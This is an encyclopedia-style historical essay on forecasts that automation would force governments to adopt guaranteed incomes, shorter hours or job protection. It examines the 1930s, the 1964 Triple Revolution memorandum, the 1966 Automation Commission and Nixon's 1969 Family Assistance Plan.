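# Predicted political responses to technological unemployment: the record since the 1960s

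## The forecasts and how to judge them

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. People have feared it since the first factories. Since the 1960s, those who predict it have usually also predicted that governments, faced with millions of people whom employers no longer need, will have to guarantee everyone an income, shorten the working week or protect existing jobs. Writers and officials have made this prediction about the automatic machine tools of the 1960s, the microchip, robots and, since 2023, generative AI.

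The prediction has an economic part and a political part. The political part is easier to check because legislatures keep records of bills, roll calls and statutes.

### Unemployment and displacement

The best-known definition of technological unemployment comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he wrote that it happens when ways of economising on labour outrun "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He called it a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and thought a fifteen-hour week might one day share out the remaining work.

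The definition compares two rates, so one factory closing is not enough to meet it. Everyday usage is looser. A witness in the hearings published as *Unemployment in the United States* used the term for any men who had lost their jobs to machinery, and many later writers have done the same. The better word for that is displacement, the loss of particular jobs in particular places, which can happen while overall unemployment is low.

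The US Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in 1964 to study automation. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), built its analysis on the distinction between jobs and work: "technology eliminates jobs, not work." Coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and American factories employed 700,000 fewer production and maintenance workers than at the end of the Korean war. Yet the national unemployment rate had fallen to about 4 percent by the time the commission reported.

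The commission explained this with some arithmetic. The unemployment rate falls only if

growth of output > growth of the labour force + growth of output per hour − yearly decline in hours worked.

By the commission's figures, output per hour rose 2.8 percent a year in the postwar years and the labour force grew 1.5 percent, while hours per worker fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percent. At those rates, output has to grow by roughly 4 percent a year to keep the unemployment rate steady. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by a little over 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. Faster technical progress raises output per hour, and so raises the growth needed to keep unemployment steady. Whether the economy grows that fast depends on total demand, which the commission thought governments could manage through taxes and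 spending. Someone who expects mass technological unemployment has to believe either that output per hour will grow too fast for any feasible growth in demand to keep up, or that machines will meet the new demand with hardly any workers.

Displacement requires no such assumption and happens continually. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Worker Displacement* (2026), counted 7.4 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because a plant closed or moved, work ran short, or the employer abolished their position or shift. Of the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years, 66.1 percent were employed again in January 2026. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, about half earned as much as before. The bureau does not ask whether machines caused the job losses, so the figures do not separate technological displacement from other kinds.

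### The three responses

Forecasters have mostly named three things that governments would do.

A guaranteed income is any public scheme that sets a floor under everyone's income, whether or not they work. It has two main designs. A negative income tax makes payments through the tax system that shrink gradually as a person's earnings rise. A universal basic income pays every person the same amount of cash at regular intervals, with no means test or work requirement.

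Cutting hours to employ more people is called work sharing. If each worker does less, the same amount of work needs more workers. The fall in hours is the last term in the commission's sum, and a faster fall lowers the growth rate the economy needs.

Job protection covers laws and union contracts that forbid employers to dismiss workers replaced by machines, or make dismissing them expensive.

### Forecasts and demands

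People quote three different kinds of statement as "predictions" about these policies, and whether a later reader can fairly call one wrong depends on which kind it is.

Some predictions are plain forecasts that a policy or a change will come. The futurist Herman Kahn predicted in 1967 that Americans would get a four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday, as Daniel Akst recounts in *Automation Anxiety*, an essay on the 1960s debate. Working hours had fallen by a quarter in the first half of the century, and Kahn assumed the trend would continue.

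Others are conditional forecasts that the policy will follow if machines take enough jobs. In the same essay, Akst writes that as automation enriches some people at the expense of others, the United States will inevitably move towards universal programmes such as medical coverage, "if only to maintain social peace". This sort of claim is more useful because it includes a mechanism, governments' fear of what will happen if they do not act.

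The record also includes demands, and a demand that goes unmet, even for sixty years, is not a failed forecast. The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964, for example, called for an adequate income "as a matter of right". People who make demands often doubt that they will be met. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for the long-term unemployed. Five of its members, among them the union leader Walter Reuther, added a comment that the obstacles were "essentially political", because too few people in power felt any urgency.

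Some statements do not fit neatly into one type. A union official told *Life* magazine in 1963 that 60 percent of the members at one plant would lose their jobs unless the working week got shorter. This is worded as a forecast, but the official was predicting unemployment without a shorter week and gave no reason to expect that the week would be shortened.

### Condition and response

A forecast of the political consequences of automation therefore has two halves, a condition (mass unemployment will come) and a response (politics will answer it in a given way). Once the halves are apart, four verdicts are possible:

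1. Both came. The forecast was right.
2. The condition failed, so the response was never tested.
3. The condition held and nothing followed.
4. The condition held and something else followed.

Only the last two count against a forecaster's understanding of politics. If the mass unemployment never arrived, the forecaster was wrong about the economy, but the claim about governments remains untested.

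Sometimes a war, an election or a budget fight brings about a policy without the unemployment that was supposed to cause it. This does not make the forecast correct, because its condition was not met. A forecast of "shorter hours" is also much easier to meet than a forecast of a thirty-hour week. A shortage of jobs in one region or trade is not the general unemployment that most of the forecasts assumed, although it is a good test of a forecast about displaced workers.

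"Something else" in the fourth verdict usually means adjustment assistance or an automatic response. Adjustment assistance is retraining, relocation money and extended benefits for workers who have lost their jobs. An automatic response is growth in an existing programme as more people qualify for it, without any new political decision. The economic historians Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) distinguish active from automatic responses in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*. Their example of an automatic response is US disability insurance, which expanded as factory jobs disappeared, although Congress had created it for other reasons.

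### The 1930s as a benchmark

The United States has met the condition of mass unemployment once in the past hundred years, if the cause is set aside. The unemployment rate rose from 3.2 percent in 1929 to 24.9 percent in 1933, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession* (2009). Employers outside farming cut 24.3 percent of their jobs. The unemployment rate was still 19.0 percent in 1938. These unemployment rates are later reconstructions, since the government ran no monthly survey until 1940, and they count people on federal work relief as unemployed. The economist Darby's *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* counts those people as employed, which lowers the rates for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 points. That would put the 1938 rate between 12 and 15 percent, which is still mass unemployment.

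All three of the familiar responses, or something close to them, were on the table in Washington.

Shorter working hours came closest to becoming law. President Hoover had already tried to persuade industry to cut hours instead of jobs when, in 1932, Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill that the American Federation of Labor had drafted. The bill would have barred from interstate and foreign trade any goods from a workplace where employees worked more than five days a week or six hours a day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*. Black hoped it would create 6 million jobs, according to another entry, *Thirty-Hour Week*, and the Senate passed it by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933.

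According to *That time America almost had a 30-hour work week* in The Day, observers expected the House to follow. The Labor Secretary, Frances Perkins, supported the bill in public but privately went back to Black twice. "I tried my best to talk him out of it," she remembered in an oral history held by Columbia University. President Roosevelt thought the hours rule too rigid, and the Senate vote pushed the administration into writing a broader bill. This became the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which let industries agree on codes of wages and hours. Alongside the codes, employers signed more than 2.3 million agreements, covering 16.3 million workers, to hold the week to between 35 and 40 hours, according to *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* by the Labor Department's historian Jonathan Grossman.

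The Supreme Court struck down the recovery act in May 1935. That August the Senate again considered a thirty-hour week, as a substitute for the text of a different bill, and rejected it by 61 votes to 23, according to the roll-call archive Voteview. Unemployment was still high. A cabinet-level committee had reported that year that about 10 million workers had no job except relief work. But Congress had by then spent two years on other remedies.

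Black later sponsored the Fair Labor Standards Act, and its supporters reused the argument that shorter hours would create jobs. The bill originally set a 40-hour limit. Grossman found that almost all of the 72 amendments proposed in Congress would have weakened it. The act that Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938 initially set a maximum of 44 hours, in industries that employed about a fifth of the labour force. Federal law did therefore limit hours, but five years after the worst of the unemployment and at a level that few of the original campaigners would have called work sharing.

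Income support followed a similar path. The Committee on Economic Security, which drew up the plan behind the Social Security Act of 1935, stated its aim as "the assurance of an adequate income to each human being", a phrase that would also fit a guaranteed income. Its proposals were much narrower. It wanted pensions for the old, grants for children without a breadwinner, and unemployment insurance that would pay about half a worker's wage, up to 15 dollars a week, for up to about 16 weeks. Even at full employment, the insurance would have covered only half of workers. It would not directly help people who were already unemployed until they found jobs and began to earn new rights. For everyone else who was fit to work, the committee preferred jobs to cash, and it recommended public employment as a permanent policy.

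Public employment was also the closest thing to job protection. The federal government did little to stop private dismissals in those years, but it hired on a huge scale. The workers Darby reclassified from unemployed to employed numbered between 2 and 3.5 million.

A forecaster who in 1930 had foreseen 25 percent unemployment and concluded that Americans would get a thirty-hour week or an income for all would receive the fourth verdict. The response was large, and some of it has lasted ninety years, but it was consistently tied to work. Although the thirty-hour bill failed, it hurried the administration into acting. Forecasters tend to miss the possibility that a failed proposal can bring about the law that replaces it.

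### Why a depression is an imperfect stand-in

The obvious objection to this benchmark is that most of the jobless in the 1930s were out of work because spending had collapsed, not because machines had replaced them. Vickers and Ziebarth write that, in hindsight, the decade's unemployment was "clearly cyclical and not structural". Machines played some part, as mechanisation pushed older skilled men out of factories and tractors and mechanical pickers displaced sharecroppers. The economic historian Alexander Field, whose work Vickers and Ziebarth draw on, even ranks 1929 to 1941 as the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history.

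This matters less for a study of politics, because politicians act on what they believe. Many people at the time thought the unemployment was technological, and Vickers and Ziebarth say this belief stimulated the debate that produced the New Deal. They describe the New Deal as a response to structural change that the government improvised during a cyclical crisis, and they do not find it reassuring.

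Other differences are harder to dismiss. In a depression, output falls along with employment. In March 1932, only 26 percent of the firms that answered a federal questionnaire were running full-time schedules. If automation caused mass unemployment, plants would be busy and goods plentiful, so there would be far more to share. That might make a guaranteed income easier to win than it was in 1935. Funding it would be a separate problem. The Committee on Economic Security wanted to fund unemployment insurance from a payroll tax, which it estimated would have raised 1,040 million dollars in 1929 and only 560 million in 1932. Large-scale automation would shrink the same tax base, and economic recovery would not restore it.

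The committee's 16 weeks also rested on the assumption that a worker would normally return to the old job or soon find another. That was reasonable in a slump, at least a milder one, but it fails if the job has gone for good. A legislature that could not assume this might choose quite differently from the Congress of 1935.

Speed may matter most. During the Depression, American unemployment rose by more than 21 points in four years, and no industry except government escaped. Vickers and Ziebarth find that new technologies have usually taken decades to work through an economy. Job losses that come one trade and one town at a time don't create a moment like April 1933, when a majority of the Senate would vote for almost anything that promised jobs. The Congress of the 1930s also had few federal programmes to build on, and no federal unemployment insurance or old-age pensions. Later Congresses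 have had programmes that grow automatically when people lose work, which helps the unemployed but also eases the pressure on politicians to do anything new.

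## The Triple Revolution memorandum and the Automation Commission, 1964 to 1966

The next big American scare about machines replacing workers came around 1960, when unemployment was about a quarter of its Depression peak. In the good years between recessions, the rate rose from 2.9 percent in 1953 to 4.3 percent in 1957 and 5.5 percent in 1960, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). It averaged 6.7 percent in 1961. In February of that year, *Time* reported that many labour experts blamed automation for much of the unemployment, according to excerpts in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014).

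The President's Council of Economic Advisers thought more investment and consumer spending would lower the unemployment rate. Others thought no amount of spending would help workers whose skills machines had made worthless. In a 2020 retrospective, The American Interest called the two camps expansionists and structuralists.

### The memorandum

On 22 March 1964 a group calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, with copies to congressional leaders and the Secretary of Labor. It took the structuralist side and went well beyond it. The memorandum described three simultaneous revolutions, in weapons, human rights and production. Most of the text is about the change in production, which the committee called cybernation, meaning automation run by computers.

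Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and the printed memorandum lists 34 names at the end. W. H. Ferry, a vice-president of a foundation called the Fund for the Republic, led the effort. The other signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, Michael Harrington, who wrote about poverty in *The Other America*, and Bayard Rustin, who had organised the March on Washington. Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of the student left also signed, as did the president of the packinghouse workers' union and the publisher of *Scientific American*. Only a handful were economists, and one of them, Gunnar Myrdal, added that he was in broad agreement, "though not entirely so".

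"The Triple Revolution" argued that most people in industrial countries get their income through a job, so their claim on goods depends on having helped to make them. Cybernated factories, it said, could turn out almost unlimited goods with little human help. The people they displaced would fall back on unemployment insurance, Social Security or relief, which paid so little that they became "minimum consumers". Because they bought less, factories produced less and other workers lost their jobs. Factories and people could therefore both stay idle for years. The memorandum concluded that the link between jobs and incomes had become the main brake on production.

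An expansionist could accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. If goods go unmade because people cannot afford them, the government can cut taxes or spend more. The country needed schools, roads, houses and clean water, and building them seemed to offer enough work for everybody. The committee answered that Congress kept turning down the spending, and that machines would do much of the extra work anyway, in public services as well as in industry. It estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level.

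### The committee's figures

The committee correctly wrote that official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent so far in the 1960s. The rate was about 15 percent among teenagers and about 30 percent among Black teenagers. The committee believed that the official count of 4 million unemployed missed another 4 million, because it left out people who had given up looking for work. Economists usually reply that people leave the labour force for many reasons, but this casts more doubt on the size of the undercount than on its existence.

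The memorandum's figure for job creation was more striking and less sound. Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, the committee wrote, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". Ben Seligman, a union economist who signed the memorandum, broke down a near-identical figure in Commentary, though he dated it 1957 to 1963. He attributed 46 percent of the new jobs to government hiring, 19 percent to government purchases and 16 percent to nonprofit institutions. Another 14 percent were part-time jobs created by private demand, and 5 percent were full-time jobs created by industry's own efforts.

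The 200,000 is that last 5 percent, which excludes every part-time job and every job in a company that filled a government order. Adding those back gives 38 percent, or about 1.6 million jobs. Private hiring was still weak, but unemployment was low in 1957 and the economy was slack in the early 1960s, so the comparison would have shown weak hiring regardless of automation.

The committee also reported that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, and expected it to rise faster still. The figure was about right, but three years of growth did not necessarily show a trend. Output per hour usually jumps when an economy leaves a recession, because firms put idle staff and equipment to work before they hire.

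The poverty figures in "The Triple Revolution" fitted its argument least well. The memorandum put the number of poor Americans at 38 million and described them as a class that cybernation was pushing out of the economy. Two years later the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress counted 35 million. It found that about half of them lived in households whose breadwinner worked full-time, so their poverty came from low pay rather than unemployment.

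### What the signers predicted and what they demanded

In the covering letter the signers predicted that these changes would compel radical public measures "in the very near future and whether we like it or not". They also warned of "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the country did not adopt policies like theirs. They probably meant that disorder, or the fear of it, would compel the measures, since the warning would be unnecessary if the measures were coming anyway.

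The memorandum contains little on how that would work. The committee called Black Americans the most insistent voice and expected millions of poor people of every colour to stand behind them. It also complained that Congress had rejected most of the milder proposals already before it, a record that gave little reason to expect much bolder laws soon.

The memorandum's main demand was an adequate income for every individual and family as a right, whether or not they worked. This income would replace what the signers called a "patchwork" of programs, from unemployment insurance to relief. The signers did not specify an amount, or whether the money should go to everyone, as in a universal basic income, or only to people below some income threshold, as in a negative income tax.

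Because the change would take time, most of the signers also backed a programme for the transition. They wanted to train an extra 100,000 teachers a year and build 700,000 to 1,000,000 low-cost homes a year. They proposed spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, which would have employed 300,000 to 400,000 people by their estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 jobs per billion. They also called for public transport, cheap power from coal in depressed areas, heavier taxes on excess profits, and unions for the unemployed. They wanted the government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed of cybernation, although elsewhere the memorandum dismissed the idea of slowing technology down.

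Robert Theobald, a consulting economist whose ideas had shaped much of the memorandum, and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker, signed it but rejected this programme in a footnote. They held that machines would fill any new openings for conventional work while people moved to new forms of "work" and "leisure". They therefore saw public works and house building as part of the old economy of scarcity.

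On the memorandum's own premises, they had a point. If machines were about to take over production, a plan to put hundreds of thousands of people to work on dams and harbours made little sense. The majority had partly conceded this, writing that it would be "deceptive" to present public investment as likely to produce full employment. But the majority's programme had some chance of passing Congress, while the income guarantee had almost none.

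### The White House reply

Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel to the President, answered Ferry on 6 April. He wrote that Johnson had already sent Congress the legislation for the war on poverty, set up a committee on the economic effects of changes in defence spending, and asked Congress for a commission on technological change. White promised that officials would give the memorandum "thoughtful consideration" but did not mention the guaranteed income.

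The idea of a commission on automation predated the memorandum. Senator Jacob Javits had introduced a resolution for one in July 1963, and other senators had followed with bills of their own, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing held the same month. Javits's resolution named several kinds of help, including retraining, relocation, early retirement and temporary payments to the unemployed. Congress created the commission through *Public Law 88-444* (1964), which Johnson signed on 19 August.

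### The commission's diagnosis

The commission had fourteen members. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, who was president of the University of Iowa, and Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were the only economists. The other members included the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leaders Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne and Albert Hayes, and Whitney Young, who led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. The business members included Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers because his company made and sold them.

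Congress had asked the commission to look ten years ahead. Its members described the view that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete and wrote, "We dissent from this view." Output per hour had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 percent a year since then. They considered this a substantial increase but not a sharp break. Outside farming, the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent.

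The commission also looked at how long inventions take to spread. A study of 20 major innovations found that the average time from discovery to first commercial use had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 years after the Second World War. The commission estimated that an innovation then took perhaps five more years to have a large effect on the economy. Any technology able to transform the economy by the mid-1970s therefore had to be visible already in 1966, and the members could see none. This was a good argument about the next ten years, but it does not hold beyond about twenty, and the members did not claim that it did.

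The commission blamed the high unemployment since the Korean war on weak demand rather than machines, and ultimately on the governments that had allowed demand to stay weak. To explain why the least educated were still the most likely to be out of work, it compared the labour market to a queue. Employers start at the front, with the workers they find most attractive, and stop when they have enough. Schooling decides a person's place in the queue, and total spending decides how far down it employers go. Uneducated people who look unemployable in a slack year may therefore find work in a good one.

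The structuralists expected the opposite, so this could be tested. They thought machines had outrun the abilities of the least educated, and that extra spending would therefore mostly help other people. Congress cut taxes in early 1964, and during 1965 unemployment fell most among the least educated. The rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent for workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent for high school graduates, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent for college graduates.

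The commission agreed with the memorandum that Black workers bore far too much of the burden. It warned that if nonwhite workers kept only their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate.

### The arithmetic for 1960 to 1965

The commission's rule was that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the labour force plus output per hour, less the yearly fall in hours. Between 1960 and 1965, output grew by 4.6 percent a year. The trend growth of output per hour was 2.8 percent, and the trend fall in hours was 0.3 to 0.4 percent, say 0.35. The commission gave no labour-force growth for exactly these years, so the simplest course is to start with its figure for the late 1950s, 1.5 percent:

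growth needed to hold unemployment steady = 1.5 + 2.8 − 0.35 = 3.95 percent a year

growth to spare = 4.6 − 3.95 = 0.65 points a year

Over five years that comes to a little more than 3 points, which would have taken unemployment from 5.6 percent to about 2.4. The actual rate at the end of 1965 was 4.1 percent, a fall of 1.5 points. So unemployment did fall, but by about half as much as the rule implied.

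Faster labour force growth cannot explain the gap. The rule would predict a fall of about 1.25 points if the labour force had grown by 1.9 percent a year, the rate the commission expected after 1965. But the commission's figures show that employment rose by 1.1 million a year between 1960 and 1965, or about 1.6 percent. For unemployment to have fallen by only 1.5 points in that time, the labour force must have grown by about 1.3 percent a year, which is slower than the first calculation assumed.

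The difference has to come from output per worker, which grew by about 3 percent a year if output grew by 4.6 percent and employment by 1.6. That is roughly half a point more than the trend figures imply. Hours contributed a little because they barely fell, from an average of 2,006 per worker in 1961 to 1,999 in 1964. The rest was faster productivity growth. Seligman put productivity growth in the private economy at 3.6 percent a year for 1960 to 1963.

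"The Triple Revolution" was therefore right that productivity growth had sped up and that this kept unemployment higher than it would otherwise have been. But it wrongly assumed that output could not grow fast enough to make up for it.

The commission credited the tax cut for the growth, but by the time it reported, the Vietnam War was also adding to demand. The American Interest attributes the later fall in unemployment to the war. The 1964 memorandum claimed that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, which its signers expected to shrink. The source of the growth makes little difference to the economic question, since an order for helicopters creates jobs in the same way as a tax cut. It may matter to the political question, which is harder because nobody can show from these years that Congress would have spent as much on peaceful purposes. The commission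 urged that the country never again present the spectacle of "wartime prosperity and peacetime unemployment".

### Jobs and an income floor

The commission mainly recommended keeping demand steady. For people whom employers would still pass over, it proposed that the government act as employer of last resort. Congress would start a five-year programme with about $2 billion, enough for some 500,000 full-time jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and other public services, and enlarge it each year if it worked. The members thought the country could use up to 5.3 million such jobs. They called employing the unemployed almost costless, because the unemployed already consume and would now also produce something. The initial $2 billion equalled the memorandum's minimum for public works.

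The commission proposed a floor under family income for people who could not or should not work. Less than a quarter of the poor received any public assistance. Families with dependent children received an average of $34 a month per person and lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar they earned. In many places a family could not get help while an able-bodied man lived in the house, which gave fathers a reason to leave.

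The Automation Commission asked Congress to seriously study a "minimum income allowance", or negative income tax. It pointed out that a family of five paid no income tax whether it earned $500 a year or $3,500, and that payments could extend the tax scale below zero. Unlike existing relief, the allowance would still leave people better off if they worked. Versions by Milton Friedman, James Tobin and others would cost between $2 billion and more than $20 billion a year, depending on how high the income floor was.

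The commission's position resembled the memorandum's demand, but the reasons were different. The signers of the memorandum wanted an income for all because work was disappearing. The commission thought that nearly everyone should earn a living, and observed that the people who most needed an income floor, such as the old, the disabled and families without a breadwinner, had not necessarily been harmed by machines. Technology was relevant because it had made the country rich enough to pay for the floor. "Our concern here is for economic progress, not fear of technological change," the members wrote. They arrived at the idea of a guaranteed income without predicting mass unemployment, when the unemployment rate was 4 percent and falling.

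Five commission members, Reuther, Beirne, Hayes, Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, called the remaining obstacles political. They said the country was slow to deal with human need but quick to respond to a military challenge. The three union leaders among them also wanted national economic planning, as the memorandum's signers did. Philip Sporn, an electric power executive on the commission, opposed even a permanent body to discuss national goals.

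### What happened next

Unemployment averaged 3.8 percent in 1966 and 3.5 percent in 1969. In February 1969 it was 3.3 percent for the third month running, according to the government bulletin *Employment and Unemployment Developments, February 1969* (1969). Employment averaged 77.9 million in 1969, up from 70.4 million in 1964. The mass unemployment that the signers forecast had not occurred by 1966, so their claim about what it would force governments to do was never tested.

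Congress did not enact the commission's two boldest proposals, public service jobs and a guaranteed income, as proposed. It funded public service jobs under the Emergency Employment Act of 1971, after unemployment had risen again. President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, a form of guaranteed income, failed in Congress. The states kept their employment offices, which the commission had wanted to make federal, and Congress never set up a national system of free schooling to grade 14. Congress did act on more modest ideas. It raised Social Security benefits in 1967, and in 1974 it created federal insurance for private pensions, which the commission had recommended studying. The retraining programme that the commission wanted to enlarge dated from 1962, before either document.

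Conversable Economist remarks that the proposals now sound "fairly extreme", although the commission's account of the problem sounds modern. The members were respected, mainstream figures with a friendly President and a large Democratic majority in Congress, but they still could not get a jobs guarantee or an income floor. Low unemployment probably hurt their case because it removed Congress's reason for appointing them, and by 1966 Washington was worried about inflation instead.

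### Early, or wrong?

The memorandum's defenders say that its signers were right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. The blog Work's New Age (2014) argues that the worst effects may still come, though they did not come as fast as the committee expected. The blogger admits that the committee missed the growth of service jobs. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, made a similar defense in *Rise of the Robots* (2015), pointing to stagnant wages and workers' shrinking share of income since the 1970s. Daniel Bell, by contrast, dismissed the fully automated economy as a social-science fiction of the early 1960s.

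Manufacturing gives the memorandum's defenders some support. According to The American Interest, factory output kept rising after the 1960s while factory jobs shrank as a share of employment, and from about 2000 the number of those jobs also fell. Some economists attribute most of those losses to trade. However, "The Triple Revolution" predicted rising output with fewer jobs across the whole economy, and in "the very near future". The prediction would be hard to disprove if it could come sixty years early and still count as correct.

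A review of the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 made a better case for the memorandum. The reviewer imagined a commission on the employment of horses, meeting in 1907. It would have found that the number of working horses had risen for as long as anyone had counted, and would have advised the government to keep up demand. Then came cars, trucks and tractors. The economy kept growing, but machines met the extra demand for transport and ploughing, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved the horses' jobs. The commission could not rebut this argument with its arithmetic, which assumed that people would do the additional work. Its members could reasonably say that nothing of the kind would happen by 1976, and they were right.

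The reviewer argued that what had happened to horses would "under no circumstances" be allowed to happen to human beings, because incomes in a rich democracy depend less and less on blind economic forces and more and more on votes, which horses never had. This political forecast was more confident than the signers' own, since it depended on neither disorder nor a mass movement. The reviewer proposed a negative income tax as the means, and thought that, if taken seriously, it could by itself make up for whatever labour-saving machines took from workers' share of the national income.

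## Guaranteed income in the US Congress, 1969 to 1975

In August 1969 President Richard Nixon asked Congress to guarantee a minimum income to every family with children. Unemployment was lower that year than at any time since the Korean War. The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970 and 1971, but it never became law.

### How a negative income tax works

Nixon's plan was a form of negative income tax, which the free-market economist Milton Friedman had proposed and the more liberal James Tobin had taken up. Two numbers define such a scheme. The guarantee, G, is what a family receives if it has no other income. The withdrawal rate, t, is the share of each dollar earned that the government takes back by shrinking the payment. A family that earns E therefore receives

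payment = G − t × E

until its earnings reach the break-even income, G ÷ t, where the payment falls to zero.

In 1966 Tobin gave an example of a guaranteed income in a magazine column, which The Saturday Evening Post's *50 Years Ago This Week* (2016) reprinted. The tax office would pay $400 for each member of a family with no income and reduce the payment by a third of a dollar for every dollar the family earned. Payments would stop when income reached $1,200 per person, or $4,800 for a family of four.

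The same formula explains why people who liked the idea could still disagree about every actual version. No plan could combine a high floor, a low withdrawal rate and a small budget. If Congress had doubled the $400 and kept the same withdrawal rate, the break-even income for a family of four would have doubled to $9,600, and the government would have been sending money to families well into the middle class. To keep the break-even income at $4,800, it would have had to withdraw two thirds of every dollar earned, which would have left little reason to take a low-paid job.

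Economists agreed to an unusual degree on the principle of a guaranteed income. In 1968 James Tobin, John Kenneth Galbraith, Paul Samuelson, Harold Watts and Robert Lampman wrote a public letter calling on the country to guarantee everyone an income at least as high as the official poverty line. About 1,200 other economists signed it, and the New York Times put it on the front page, according to Jacobin's *Nixon’s Basic Income Plan* (2016).

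### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

According to the historian Michelmore's *“The New American Majority” and the Changing Politics of Welfare*, which draws on White House files, Nixon became interested in welfare through a newspaper story about fraud in New York City. Welfare here meant Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which the states ran partly with federal money and which mostly supported single mothers. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a liberal on Nixon's staff, persuaded him that the programme needed a national minimum benefit. Worth Bateman, who had worked on welfare under President Johnson, then suggested also paying families whose breadwinner worked but earned very little. A group of officials turned this into a negative income tax, in a draft they called the "Christian Working Man's Anti-Communist National Defense Rivers and Harbors Act of 1969".

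Nixon's economic adviser Arthur Burns fought the draft for months. It would cost about $4 billion in its first year, compared with roughly $1 billion for the plan Burns preferred. Burns also pointed out that there had been "no clamor by the working poor for income supplements". Nixon sided with Moynihan and the Labor Secretary, George Shultz, who replied that the money would go to low-paid white workers and to the South, whose votes Nixon wanted.

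In his *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System* (1969), Nixon set out the payments. A family would get $500 a year for each of its first two members and $300 for each one after that, which made $1,600 for a family of four. The government would ignore the first $720 of yearly earnings, to cover the costs of going to work, and then withdraw 50 cents for each further dollar. So for a family of four earning more than $720,

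payment = 1,600 − 0.5 × (E − 720)

The payment reaches zero when half of the excess over $720 equals $1,600, at earnings of 720 + 3,200 = $3,920.

| Earnings in a year | Withdrawn from the $1,600 | Federal payment | Earnings plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $720 | $0 | $1,600 | $2,320 |
| $1,000 | $140 | $1,460 | $2,460 |
| $2,000 | $640 | $960 | $2,960 |
| $3,000 | $1,140 | $460 | $3,460 |
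| $3,920 | $1,600 | $0 | $3,920 |

A mother who went from no earnings to $2,000 would thus keep $1,360 of her earnings, or 68 cents of each dollar. A father who already earned $3,000 and received no welfare would gain $460 a year but keep only half of any raise. The plan increased the reward for work among people on relief and reduced it among the working poor, the main new group it covered.

The $1,600 floor was well below the official poverty line, then about $3,700 for a family of four. A family needed to earn about $3,500 before the federal payment brought it up to that line. The floor came to $133 a month, while the average state payment to a family of four ranged from $39 to $263, so it would have been a large increase in some states and a cut in others. Nixon proposed that the 30 states already paying more should maintain their benefits with their own money.

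Nixon insisted that his plan was not a "guaranteed minimum income for everyone", which he said would wipe out the motive to work. It did indeed not cover everyone, since single adults and couples without children would get nothing beyond food stamps. Parents who could work, except mothers of children under school age, would have to register for a job or training, and anyone who refused a suitable offer would lose their own share of the payment. But the rest of the family would still get theirs, so every family with children would have some income that did not depend on work.

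### Automation in the case for the plan

Nixon mentions automation once in his message, when he promises that the government would run the payments "on an automated basis". He based his argument on the welfare rolls, which had grown from 5.8 million people in 1960 to more than 9 million, "all in a time when unemployment was low". He took the low unemployment as evidence that the fault lay with welfare itself, which he said drew people out of work and fathers out of their homes.

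The White House memoranda that Michelmore quotes are about cost, white resentment, the South and the Democrats, and none mentions machines. The bill's long title, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970), lists its purposes as basic benefits for poor families, incentives to work and train, and more equal treatment between states. The papers that officials sent the committee in June 1970 discuss unemployment as a risk to the budget. The Senate Finance Committee's *H.R. 16311, the Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970) includes an appendix on how much rising unemployment would add to the plan's cost.

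Automation had played a larger part a few years earlier. The Automation Commission gave the negative income tax an official endorsement of sorts in 1966. That July, FEE's *Income Without Work* (1966), an attack on the idea by the free-market writer Henry Hazlitt, cited the commission as proof that the proposal no longer came only from "a few starry-eyed private individuals". By 1969 supporters had other reasons. According to Widerquist's *Review of The Failed Welfare Revolution*, the sociologist Brian Steensland's history traces the rise of the guaranteed income to growing concern about poverty, discontent with welfare, and the endorsement of experts who agreed on little else.

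The Triple Revolution had warned that disorder would follow if the government did not act. Fear of disorder probably did help to put an income floor before Congress, though the country had hardly any unemployment by the standards of that forecast. Nixon told Congress that welfare had "added to social unrest", and Michelmore writes that Nixon hoped the plan would help restore order after years of riots in the cities. He liked to compare himself to Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative prime minister who had passed social reforms in Victorian Britain.

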